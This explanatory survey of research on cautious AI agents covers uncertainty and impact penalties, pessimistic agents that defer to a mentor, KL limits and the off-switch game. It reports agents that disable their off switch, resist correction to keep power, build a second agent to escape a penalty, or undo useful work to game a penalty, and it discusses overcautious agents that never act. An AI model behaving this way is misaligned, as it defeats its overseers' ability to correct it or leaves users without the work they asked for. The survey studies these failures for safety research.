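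Adding the same constant to the features of every option doesn't change the choices of a robot that maximises expected reward, but it may change those of a pessimistic robot. Suppose the intended reward is equally likely to be A or B, and the robot has two actions. The last two rows subtract the second action's features from both actions, which leaves every reward unchanged under A and lowers every reward by 2 under B.

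| | Reward under A | Reward under B | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second action | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First action, shifted | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second action, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first action is better by 1 on average, both before and after the shift. If we compare worst cases instead, the first action is better before the shift and the second is better after it. An uncertainty penalty has the same problem. The first action's average minus one standard deviation falls from 1 before the shift to −1 after it, while the second action's stays at 0.

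The robot therefore needs a reference point that has the same value under every possible reward. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* compares three. With the starting state as the reference, a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. With the average terrain count from training as the reference, the robot tends to do what it would have done in training. The third reference measures how much reward is available overall. The training reference worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. According to the paper, the best choice probably depends on the situation.

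The problem can arise when designers infer the reward from people's choices, which show only that one option is better than another, but not when the agent's data contain the rewards as numbers, since those numbers fix the zero point.

### Asking the designer

A robot that tracks its uncertainty can also ask its designer questions to reduce it. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) groups the environments a robot meets into batches. For each batch, the method picks the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty most. Each question offers several candidate rewards, and the designer says which one leads to the best behaviour in each environment. Until the answers resolve its uncertainty, the robot maximises its average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

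In simulated 12-by-12 grid worlds, the method found the intended reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on batch size. An earlier method that used questions about a single environment came close after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. When new terrain features kept appearing, the new method needed about 40 answers. These figures are probably optimistic for real designers, because the answers came from a program that knew the intended reward.

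While the robot was still unsure, the penalty led to safer routes but much lower rewards, a problem Liampas calls *blindness to success*. Liampas also warns of a worse problem, which is that a large enough penalty could make a robot prefer a harmful action whose reward it is certain about to a useful action whose reward it is uncertain about.

### Penalising the change itself

Impact regularisation doesn't require a measure of uncertainty. The best-known version, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could do on each. The penalty for action a in state s is

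penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where Q_i(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, and the agent can earn 10, 8 and 6 if it does nothing. If it breaks a vase on its way to a goal, it can earn 10, 2 and 6. The penalty is 6/24 = 0.25, which λ = 0.67 scales to about 0.17. With a discount factor of 0.996, a two-step detour reduces a reward of 1 by less than 0.01, so the agent walks around the vase.

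The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the reward the designer really wants. Turner and colleagues argue that breaking things tends to affect many goals at once, so an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one. In their grid worlds, as few as five random rewards were enough.

*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, counts states instead of rewards. It averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

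average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0).

R is 1 for the agent's current state, smaller for more distant states, and 0 for unreachable ones. The measure is similar to AUP with one auxiliary reward per state, but it counts only losses.

### Keeping options open without a penalty

An agent can have a reason to avoid side effects even if it simply maximises expected reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that doesn't know the true reward but will learn it at some random later time t. Until then it gets no further information. Afterwards it follows the best policy for the true reward. Its expected total is therefore

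E[ Σ γ^i R̄(s_i) + γ^t V̄(s_t) ],

where the sum covers the steps before t, γ is the discount factor, R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over all the rewards that might be the true one, and V̄(s) is the average of the *best* total the agent could then achieve from s. The best interim policy trades the first term against the second. If the chance p of learning the true reward is the same at every step, it maximises

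R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p V̄(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ.

Suppose a shed blocks a robot's shortest route. The owner is equally likely to want the shed or open ground, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step in which the owner has what they want. Knocking down the shed also adds 0.2 per step to the robot's reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Shed standing | Shed gone |
|---|---|---|
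| Reward per step if the owner wants the shed | 1 | 0.2 |
| Reward per step if the owner wants open ground | 0 | 1.2 |
| Average reward per step | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average of the best totals once the robot knows | 10.4 | 7.0 |

If the robot never learns what the owner wants, it should knock down the shed, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. If it has more than about a 6% chance of learning at each step, it should wait, because it can still knock down the shed later but can't undo the demolition.

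The robot is cautious here without an uncertainty penalty, and such a penalty wouldn't produce this caution. The reward per step has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both columns. Subtracting it leaves 0 for the standing shed and 0.2 for open ground, so a robot that plans with these figures still knocks down the shed. The worst-case rewards are the same two numbers. Uncertainty makes the robot careful only if the robot expects to learn more and plans for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed pessimism because their robot planned as if it would learn nothing further.

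In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues used this formula to score an AUP agent and an ordinary reward maximiser in two small grid worlds, revealing the true reward at step 10. In one world, the agent can push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out, and AUP did better under 780 of 1,000 random true rewards. In the other, the agent can bump into a person walking back and forth, and AUP did better under only 493. AUP's average advantage was positive in both worlds (15.59 and 1.22), and the researchers don't know why the result was weaker in the second.

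The paper also tests AUP with the reward that designers would want, which penalises the side effect, and with its exact opposite. AUP gained 472 and 495 points with the first and lost only 2 and 20 with the second, so it had kept both possibilities open. The paper proves only that the solution to this problem has a similar form to AUP, not that AUP is the best policy for it.

### Four cases

The delivery robot from earlier sections shows where the two penalties differ. In this invented example, every route earns a reward of 1. The uncertainty penalty is again one over the square root of the number of recorded rides. The impact penalty is the share of auxiliary value that the robot destroys, and we assume the robot predicts this share correctly. Both penalties have a weight of 1.

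| Route | Recorded rides | Score with uncertainty penalty | Score with impact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High street: familiar, harmless | 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Across flower beds: familiar, destructive | 400 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| New footbridge: novel, harmless | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Through a market stall: novel, destructive | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Both penalties allow the robot to take the high street and discourage it from driving through the stall, but only the impact penalty discourages it from crossing the flower beds. If couriers have always ridden across them and the recorded reward ignores the damage, the robot has no uncertainty left to penalise. Inverse reward design doesn't help either because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it assumes that the stated reward is correct for the training environment. If that environment had flower beds and the designer forgot to protect them,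 the robot infers that crossing them is fine.

The two penalties disagree in the opposite direction on the footbridge. The robot can cross it and come back without changing anything, so the impact penalty is zero, but the uncertainty penalty halves the score.

The market stall is a harder case for the impact penalty than the table suggests. With only four rides in its data, the robot may not know that stalls fall over. If it predicts no damage, its impact penalty is zero and the stall scores 1.00. The main advantage of the uncertainty penalty is that it applies even when the robot can't foresee the damage.

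In practice the penalties overlap more than this, because damage often produces unfamiliar states. If all the recordings come from an intact town, they don't cover a wrecked one. But an agent that keeps learning becomes more certain about wrecked states, so its uncertainty penalty shrinks with each flower bed it destroys. The impact penalty doesn't shrink, because each destroyed flower bed is another loss.

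If a designer subtracts both penalties, the scores are 0.95, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.10. The robot then avoids both kinds of damage, but the harmless footbridge now scores slightly worse than the flower beds.

No experiment seems to have compared the two penalties in all four cases. Lavaland tests terrain that is both novel and destructive. Almost nothing in the 2019 tests of AUP was new to the agent, because it had explored the same grid world at random for 4,000 episodes while learning the auxiliary values. It had probably pushed the crate into the corner many times before being tested on whether it would avoid doing so.

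### Too much caution

Either penalty can stop an agent from completing its task. In the 2019 tests, reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to earn any auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty was then 1 and the net reward 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that it may be unsafe to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. The useful range can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to causing harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust λ during use, raising it after observed harms and lowering it after safe actions. Their penalty is similar to AUP's and can also include uncertainty estimates.

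Under AUP, doing nothing always has a penalty of exactly zero. An uncertainty penalty favours familiar behaviour, whether or not that means doing nothing. If the recorded couriers never stopped in the middle of a junction, the robot will prefer to keep driving, because stopping there is unfamiliar.

Both penalties can also lead an agent to choose the more harmful option. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of its waste. The controller may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising λ doesn't fix this, and eventually makes the controller shut the plant down. This happens because the penalty measures the size of a change, not its value. An uncertainty penalty can similarly lead an agent to favour a harm it is sure about.

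Small actions can have large effects that no one can predict, such as a change in next year's weather. An impact penalty that compares one exact future with another therefore makes almost any action look drastic. Lindner and colleagues favour an earlier proposal to compare probabilities instead, so that moving a box has no impact on the weather if it leaves the chance of a storm the same. An uncertainty penalty that includes chance would still count the uncertainty about whether the storm will happen.

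### The baseline problem

The effects of an impact penalty depend heavily on its baseline. Researchers have mostly used three:

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it was at the start | The agent may prevent changes that others cause |
| Inaction | the world if it had never acted | The agent may undo its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if it had skipped its latest action | The agent may ignore harm that would also follow from idling |

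Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the first fault with an environment where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't restore the starting state. With a starting-state baseline, agents penalised for lost reachability or changed auxiliary values took the sushi off the belt, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it.

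With the inaction baseline, the agent isn't penalized when the sushi is eaten, since that would have happened anyway. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt, the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it exists, because in the baseline it breaks. Some agents collected the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes the agent for each change only once. It needs a simulation of the future to detect delayed effects, and it assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee inside it adds no penalty.

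The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to clean up. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door again. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. They conclude that designers need a new baseline that lets an agent undo the steps it took to reach its goal but not the goal's results. Researchers still use the stepwise version, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025).

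An uncertainty penalty avoids these faults because it implicitly uses the training data as its baseline, so it gives the agent no reason to put the vase back. But if the penalty covers uncertainty about chance events, it can also lead an agent to prevent changes by others, as with the agents that freeze moving objects. Impact penalties with an inaction baseline discourage this freezing, because stopping something that would have moved counts as a change.

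### Keeping power

An agent that wants to keep its options open also has a reason to stay switched on. Turner and colleagues (2022) warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it, so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. AUP tries to avoid this by penalising gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off switch greatly increases what the agent can achieve, so AUP penalises it heavily.

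In the 2019 tests, an AUP agent that simulated nine steps ahead left the switch alone, while a version that counted only losses disabled it. A version without the simulation also disabled the switch, because it missed the delayed effect. Krakovna and colleagues also found that agents that counted only losses disabled the switch under the inaction baseline. However, the two teams got opposite results for the starting-state baseline, so the outcome can depend on implementation details even in a tiny grid world.

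An agent can get around a penalty on gaining abilities by building a second agent to act for it, as Naiff and Goel explain in their review *Low-impact agency* (2023). The penalty measures only what the first agent can achieve, so the second can gain power freely as long as the first doesn't control it. Building a second agent does not get around a penalty on *losing* abilities.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks attainable utility preservation (AUP) above the task but below deferring to people, preserving the off switch and telling the truth, so it doesn't rely on AUP alone to protect the switch. The AUP term compares the *expected* value of each auxiliary goal before and after an action. If an action changes a goal's value from a certain 0.5 to an even chance of 0 or 1, the expected value is still 0.5, so the action isn't penalized, even though it makes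 the agent much less certain.

An uncertainty penalty discourages an agent from gaining control only if the steps involved, or their results, are unfamiliar, because the penalty contains no term for power.

### Beyond grid worlds

Most of the evidence on impact penalties comes from small environments that the agent can observe completely. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that this makes existing measures hard to apply to advanced agents, which act in open-ended settings they can't fully observe. Researchers are applying methods that estimate uncertainty about rewards to larger problems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer a distribution over possible rewards from demonstrations, including from raw pixels, and use it to plan cautiously.

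According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents when evaluating a finished system. The paper describes agents trained instead on examples of what not to do. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request was ambiguous.

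## Can pessimism guarantee that an agent causes no unprecedented harm?

In theory it can, but only for an idealised agent that nobody could run in a realistic environment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case and can hand any decision to a trusted *mentor*, such as a human operator. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never itself cause an event that has not happened before. The agent has epistemic uncertainty about which *world-model* is true, where a world-model predicts both what the agent will observe and what reward it will get.

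### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinite, and a degree of belief in each. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the past well gain weight.
2. It collects the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of its belief.
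3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of the collected models gives. It picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. That figure is the *pessimistic value*.
4. It decides whether to let the mentor act instead. It draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to its beliefs, and computes how well the mentor would do. If the result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the agent defers. It also defers whenever the pessimistic value is zero.

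Designers set β between 0 and 1, and a higher β means more pessimism. They also keep the real rewards above some small positive number, so the agent never receives a reward of zero, although it considers one possible.

Suppose the delivery robot can use the familiar high street or a new tunnel, and three world-models fit everything it has seen:

| World-model | Belief | Value of the high street | Value of the tunnel |
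|---|---|---|---|
| The tunnel is a shortcut | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The tunnel is slow | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Once the robot enters the tunnel, every reward is zero | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

The tunnel is worth 0.755 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. A robot with β = 0.6 also takes it, because the shortcut model alone covers that share of belief. With β = 0.9, the robot must include the slow-tunnel model, which lowers the tunnel's worst case to 0.5, so it stays on the high street. With β = 0.97, it includes all three models, and the tunnel's worst case falls to 0.

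Let β be 0.9, and suppose the robot is sure the mentor would take the tunnel. The random margin is uniform between 0 and 2. The robot draws the shortcut model 70% of the time. The mentor's value is then 0.9, which exceeds the pessimistic value of 0.6 by more than the margin if the margin is below 0.3, a 15% chance. The robot therefore defers on about 10% of steps. If the mentor drives through the tunnel and earns a reward, this rules out the third model and shows whether the tunnel is fast, so the robot may later take it on its own. If β is 0.97 and the tunnel becomes the only option, the pessimistic value is zero and the robot always defers.

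### What Cohen and Hutter prove

The results assume that the agent's list of world-models includes the true environment and that its list of guesses about the mentor's policy includes the real one. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor approaches zero.

The safety result concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. For β close enough to 1, the agent probably never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time, over its whole lifetime. If E ever happens, the mentor took the action that first caused it. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, and the designers need to know only an upper limit on how hard E is to compute. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen gives "Everyone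 is probably about to be dead" as an example of such an event (michaelcohen, 2020).

The proof gives the true environment a pessimistic twin:

1. The twin is identical to the true environment until E happens, and pays zero forever afterwards. It is on the agent's list, because the list contains every world-model within the computing limits, and checking for E fits within them.
2. Until E happens, the twin and the true environment make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. Belief in the twin stays a fixed fraction of belief in the true environment.
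3. Belief in the true environment is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its starting level is at most 1/k.
4. If β is high enough, the agent therefore almost certainly includes the twin at every step.
5. According to the twin, an action that causes E earns nothing from then on, so its worst-case value is zero. If some other action has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none has, the agent defers.

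The third model in the tunnel example is a twin of this kind. It doesn't require supporting evidence, as long as there is no evidence against it.

### How much pessimism is enough?

The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the agent's initial belief in the twin. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 0.99999999. In this branch of theory, belief usually halves for every extra bit in a model's shortest program. If the environment and the event together take 100 bits to describe, which is very little for a real environment, 1 − β has to be about 10^−32.

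Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could first act alone for a long time, which would raise the agent's belief in the true environment. This helps with only part of the problem, because until E happens, the agent's belief in the twin stays a fixed fraction of its belief in the true environment, however long the mentor acts.

A very pessimistic agent may also not be worth having, though Cohen and Hutter show that it can surpass its mentor in a toy case where heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor flips a fair coin. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. For realistic cases, they argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should exploit any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and they "hesitantly" suggest that people very often miss such patterns.

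This argument is plausible for a β of 0.99, but the safety guarantee may need a β much closer to 1. At that level, the agent can rely only on patterns that it could hardly doubt. In the forum post, michaelcohen acknowledges that an agent with a safe β might never become particularly superhuman. In a comment there, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says it might always defer. The theorem on fading queries rules that out for any β below 1, but it gives no rate, so the agent could defer for longer than anyone would wait. Shah also compares pessimism with impact regularisation, arguing that in both cases it is unclear whether a method with no information about human values can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful.

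A lower β might be enough to prevent one important kind of harm. Suppose the agent's reward could depend either on how satisfied the operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary maximiser would gain from testing the keyboard explanation and, if it is right, from seizing the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that takes both explanations seriously expects little from seizing the keyboard, because in the worst case its reward depends only on the operators' satisfaction. Cohen and Hutter present this as motivation and say they have not settled the matter.

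### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not cover harm that has a precedent. Once the mentor has caused E, even by accident, the twin's prediction of zero reward has failed, so the agent is free to cause E again. The guarantee also depends on how one describes the event. "Breaks a vase" may have a precedent when "breaks a hundred vases" has none, but the longer description needs a higher β.

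The guarantee may also fail to cover delayed harm. E happens at the moment of an action, so a poison that takes effect next year requires a different event, such as "takes an action that will probably lead to a death". The theorem covers that event too, but michaelcohen points out that recognising it may take far more computation than recognising the death itself. That event may then fall outside the limits that define the agent's list.

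The proof applies only if the agent's list of possible environments includes the true one. A list of all computable environments very likely does, but nobody can run an agent that uses it. A short list makes the agent tractable but probably leaves out the true environment. The forum post suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad, though it warns that such approximations might ruin the safety results.

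The theorem compares the agent's policy with the mentor's from whatever situation the agent is already in, so matching the mentor is a weak guarantee. If an early mistake has trapped the agent where every policy does badly, it matches the mentor whatever it does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned on its own path. If the mentor would have gone to "Heaven" and the agent goes to "Hell", the agent's shortfall keeps growing. The paper proves that an agent can make its average shortfall per step approach zero while asking for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the current state contains all relevant information, and that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in similar states.

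### The red button

Caution is hard to define when doing nothing is as unfamiliar as acting. Suppose an agent finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. Pressing it might start a launch or cancel one already under way.

Pressing the button and seeing it but leaving it alone are both unprecedented events. With β high enough, the agent includes a twin for each, so both options are worth zero in the worst case and the agent defers. This satisfies the theorem, but the mentor may know no more about the button than the agent does, or may answer too late. With a lower β, the agent might include only one twin and choose the option whose twin it left out. If the agent gives more weight to shorter programs, its choice could depend on how easy each event is to describe rather than how dangerous it is.

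The same problem arises in any emergency that calls for an unprecedented response. A reader of a copy of the forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* remarked that a conservative who won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances is an odd sort of conservative. Designers also have no principled way to choose β. A value that prevents disaster in one environment may make the agent useless in another, and designers would have to choose the value before knowing which environment they are in.

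An agent without a mentor depends even more on a safe default. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either do nothing or follow a fixed baseline policy. If it experiments only on inputs close to familiar ones, where a mistake can't be catastrophic, its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can achieve this, because there is no safe way to find out when acting is beneficial. The guarantee also weakens exponentially as the number of input features grows, and it doesn't cover the red button case, where even doing nothing is unsafe.

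### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

Developers already use a simpler form of caution. When they train a language model to earn a reward, they often limit its KL divergence from a base model that imitates human text, so that it won't do things people wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail because the base model is uncertain.

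Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of 0.5%. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is then only about 0.005. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes takes the action.

Training can then make such actions common. The theory concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the person. For each hypothesis, there is another in which the person behaves identically until some event E and pursues maximum reward afterwards. No data from before E can distinguish the two. So after E, the imitator gives reward-seeking behaviour a probability that depends mainly on how long a description E and the reward need, not on how many examples it has seen. This is the same construction as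 the pessimistic twin, but here it makes harm possible instead of preventing it.

The switch adds to the KL divergence only once. If the share is one in a million, switching to that behaviour adds about 14 over the agent's whole lifetime. More training data helps very little. As the simplest events appear in the data, they stop being unprecedented, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe, but the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

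Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, with an empty reply counted as neutral, 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which further silence added almost no KL divergence. With a budget of 10, it learned this only partly. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the unmodified model's teaching better than the trained agent's in 85% of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89% at a budget of 20.

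People rarely teach by staying silent. By a rough calculation, a divergence of 10 would allow this behaviour if one in 22,000 real conversations looked like it, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many do. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator, with only a small divergence, into simple behaviour that the people it imitates would not show. The theory also needs the most rewarding behaviour to be simple in general, and the experiment doesn't test this, because silence is simple whatever the reward is.

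One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which collects the most plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. For example, suppose one model gives turning left, going straight and turning right probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks for help. If the collected models include the true one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Requiring an agent to stay close to the imitator is then at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the person.

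Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Reward models in an ensemble also share some errors, which is another reason to hesitate.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a similar guarantee without a worst-case calculation. Its agent maximises ordinary expected reward. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it believes that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot.

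The agent defers to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,000, it defers once p reaches about 0.2%. When a simple event happens for the first time, p rises, because nothing in the past contradicts −L following it. The agent also follows a randomly chosen mentor occasionally, and less often over time, to learn strategies it would not have tried.

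The part of the agent that maximises reward is never the first to cause E if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Unlike the bound for the 2020 agent, this one does not depend on how complex the environment is. It also covers early repetitions. To cause E for the nth time, the maximising part needs n × log²(n + 1) to exceed L / 2^(K + C), with the logarithm in base 2. If that ratio is 100, the mentors have to cause E nine times before the maximising part can. One accident by a mentor therefore no longer permits the agent to repeat the harm.

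However, L has to double with every extra bit in the description of E, and the bound on how often the agent defers for safety grows with L. For L = 1,000, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the agent on average defers for safety on at most about 7 million steps. If K + C is 30, L has to exceed a billion and the bound rises to about 7 trillion. The actual number may be much lower. These bounds are still finite, whereas the 2020 results hold only in the limit.

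Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't be computed, that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and that it may be unable to achieve more than its mentors can. It might also build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### What survives approximation

Practical systems can replace the infinite list of world-models with a small ensemble of learned ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* does this, but it averages over the ensemble instead of taking the worst case, which can only make the agent less pessimistic. Taking the worst case would not restore the guarantee either, because the proof needs a twin world-model for every event worth avoiding, in which reward vanishes after that event. There is no particular reason to expect networks trained to fit the same data to predict that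 reward vanishes after something new.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyzes a rule like that of Golden Handcuffs when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one, in a simplified setting with a fixed time limit. Suppose that, for every policy the agent considers, the predictor's probability for any outcome is off by at most b. The estimated value may then be off by up to (L + 1)b, and designers must raise the threshold for deferring by that much to ensure that the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. With L = 1,000 and a threshold of −1, an error of 0.001 raises the threshold to about 0. An error of 0.002 raises it above 1, the highest possible value, so the agent always defers. The safety guarantee requires a large L, so the predictor must be very accurate.

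That accuracy is hardest to get where the agent needs it most. In a situation that came up in one training run out of 10,000, the predictor's error, measured as KL divergence, can be 10,000 times its average error over whole runs. In situations that never came up in training, the error has no bound.

An agent that defers at the right moments can still be unsafe in between, as one of Suwandi's examples shows. Two worlds are equally likely. In one, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The ideal agent values both actions at 0.5 and breaks the tie in favour of A. An approximate agent whose predictor overrates B, by however little, chooses B. Neither agent defers, since both expect a good result, but in the world where A is right, the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate one always fails. The theorem about Golden Handcuffs assumes the ideal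 predictor, so the example does not contradict it, but an approximate version of that agent would need a separate guarantee for the actions it takes without its mentor.

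## Does a dislike of uncertainty make an agent easier or harder to correct?

An uncertainty penalty makes an agent easier to correct if the agent can pass doubtful decisions to a competent overseer, but harder to correct if the agent is uncertain about the overseer's interventions. The uncertainty here is mostly epistemic and concerns the *reward*, meaning what an action is worth to the overseer. Both claims rest largely on argument, because nobody seems to have trained agents with and without such a penalty and then tried to correct them.

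A dislike of uncertainty should make an agent take fewer novel actions, so an overseer who knows the training data will have already seen most of what the agent does. The "survival instinct" of offline agents, their tendency to stay within their training data, supports this. But being stopped may also be unfamiliar to them, so they might avoid it too.

Auditors might also find the agent easier to predict, since it keeps to a few well-recorded paths. This argument is untested, and it holds only while those paths stay open. If the delivery robot takes the high street every day, an auditor can't tell from its record what it will do when roadworks close the street.

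An unsure agent might also ask for advice. A small game shows precisely how that choice should depend on the quality of the advice.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much the human would value a certain action. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it act or switch it off.

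Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. A perfect overseer allows it only when it is good, so waiting leads to +10 or 0. The original game has no uncertainty penalty, but the last two columns add one by subtracting λ standard deviations.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9.8 | −2.9 | −12.7 |
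| Wait for a perfect overseer | 6 | 4.9 | 3.6 | −1.3 |
| Wait for an overseer who decides at random | 1 | 7.0 | −2.5 | −9.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a perfect overseer, the robot waits even without a penalty on uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A rational human stops only bad actions, so the robot loses nothing by being stopped. The robot defers because it is uncertain and trusts the overseer. If it also dislikes uncertainty, waiting remains the best choice until λ reaches about 1.2. Above that, the robot switches itself off, which is safe but useless.

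If the overseer decides at random, waiting is never the best choice. The robot acts immediately when λ is below about 0.2 and switches itself off when λ is higher.

Real overseers fall in between. Suppose the overseer judges correctly with probability q, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability p. Waiting then averages 10(p + q − 1) and acting averages 10(2p − 1), so a robot without a penalty waits only if q is greater than p. A penalty can make the robot wait for a slightly less reliable overseer. With p = 0.6, it will wait for one who is right 55% of the time, but only if λ is between about 0.18 and 0.21.

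Once the robot is confident, the penalty can give it another reason not to wait for the overseer. If p is 0.99 and the overseer is right 95% of the time, waiting averages 9.4 and acting averages 9.8. Waiting also has the higher standard deviation, 2.4 against 2.0, because the main remaining uncertainty is whether the overseer will make a mistake. Acting without waiting is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

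They also warn against simply making an agent as unsure as possible. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Their calculations for imperfect humans assume that the robot's belief follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game in a way that lets one find the best choice for any belief.

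The result also depends on when the designer measures the uncertainty. The penalty in the table is based on the robot's uncertainty before the overseer answers. If the penalty covers only the uncertainty that remains after the answer, a perfect overseer reduces it to zero, and waiting scores 6 for any λ. The robot then never switches itself off to escape the penalty. This works only if the robot takes into account, when planning, what it will learn from the answer.

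### When the overseer knows less

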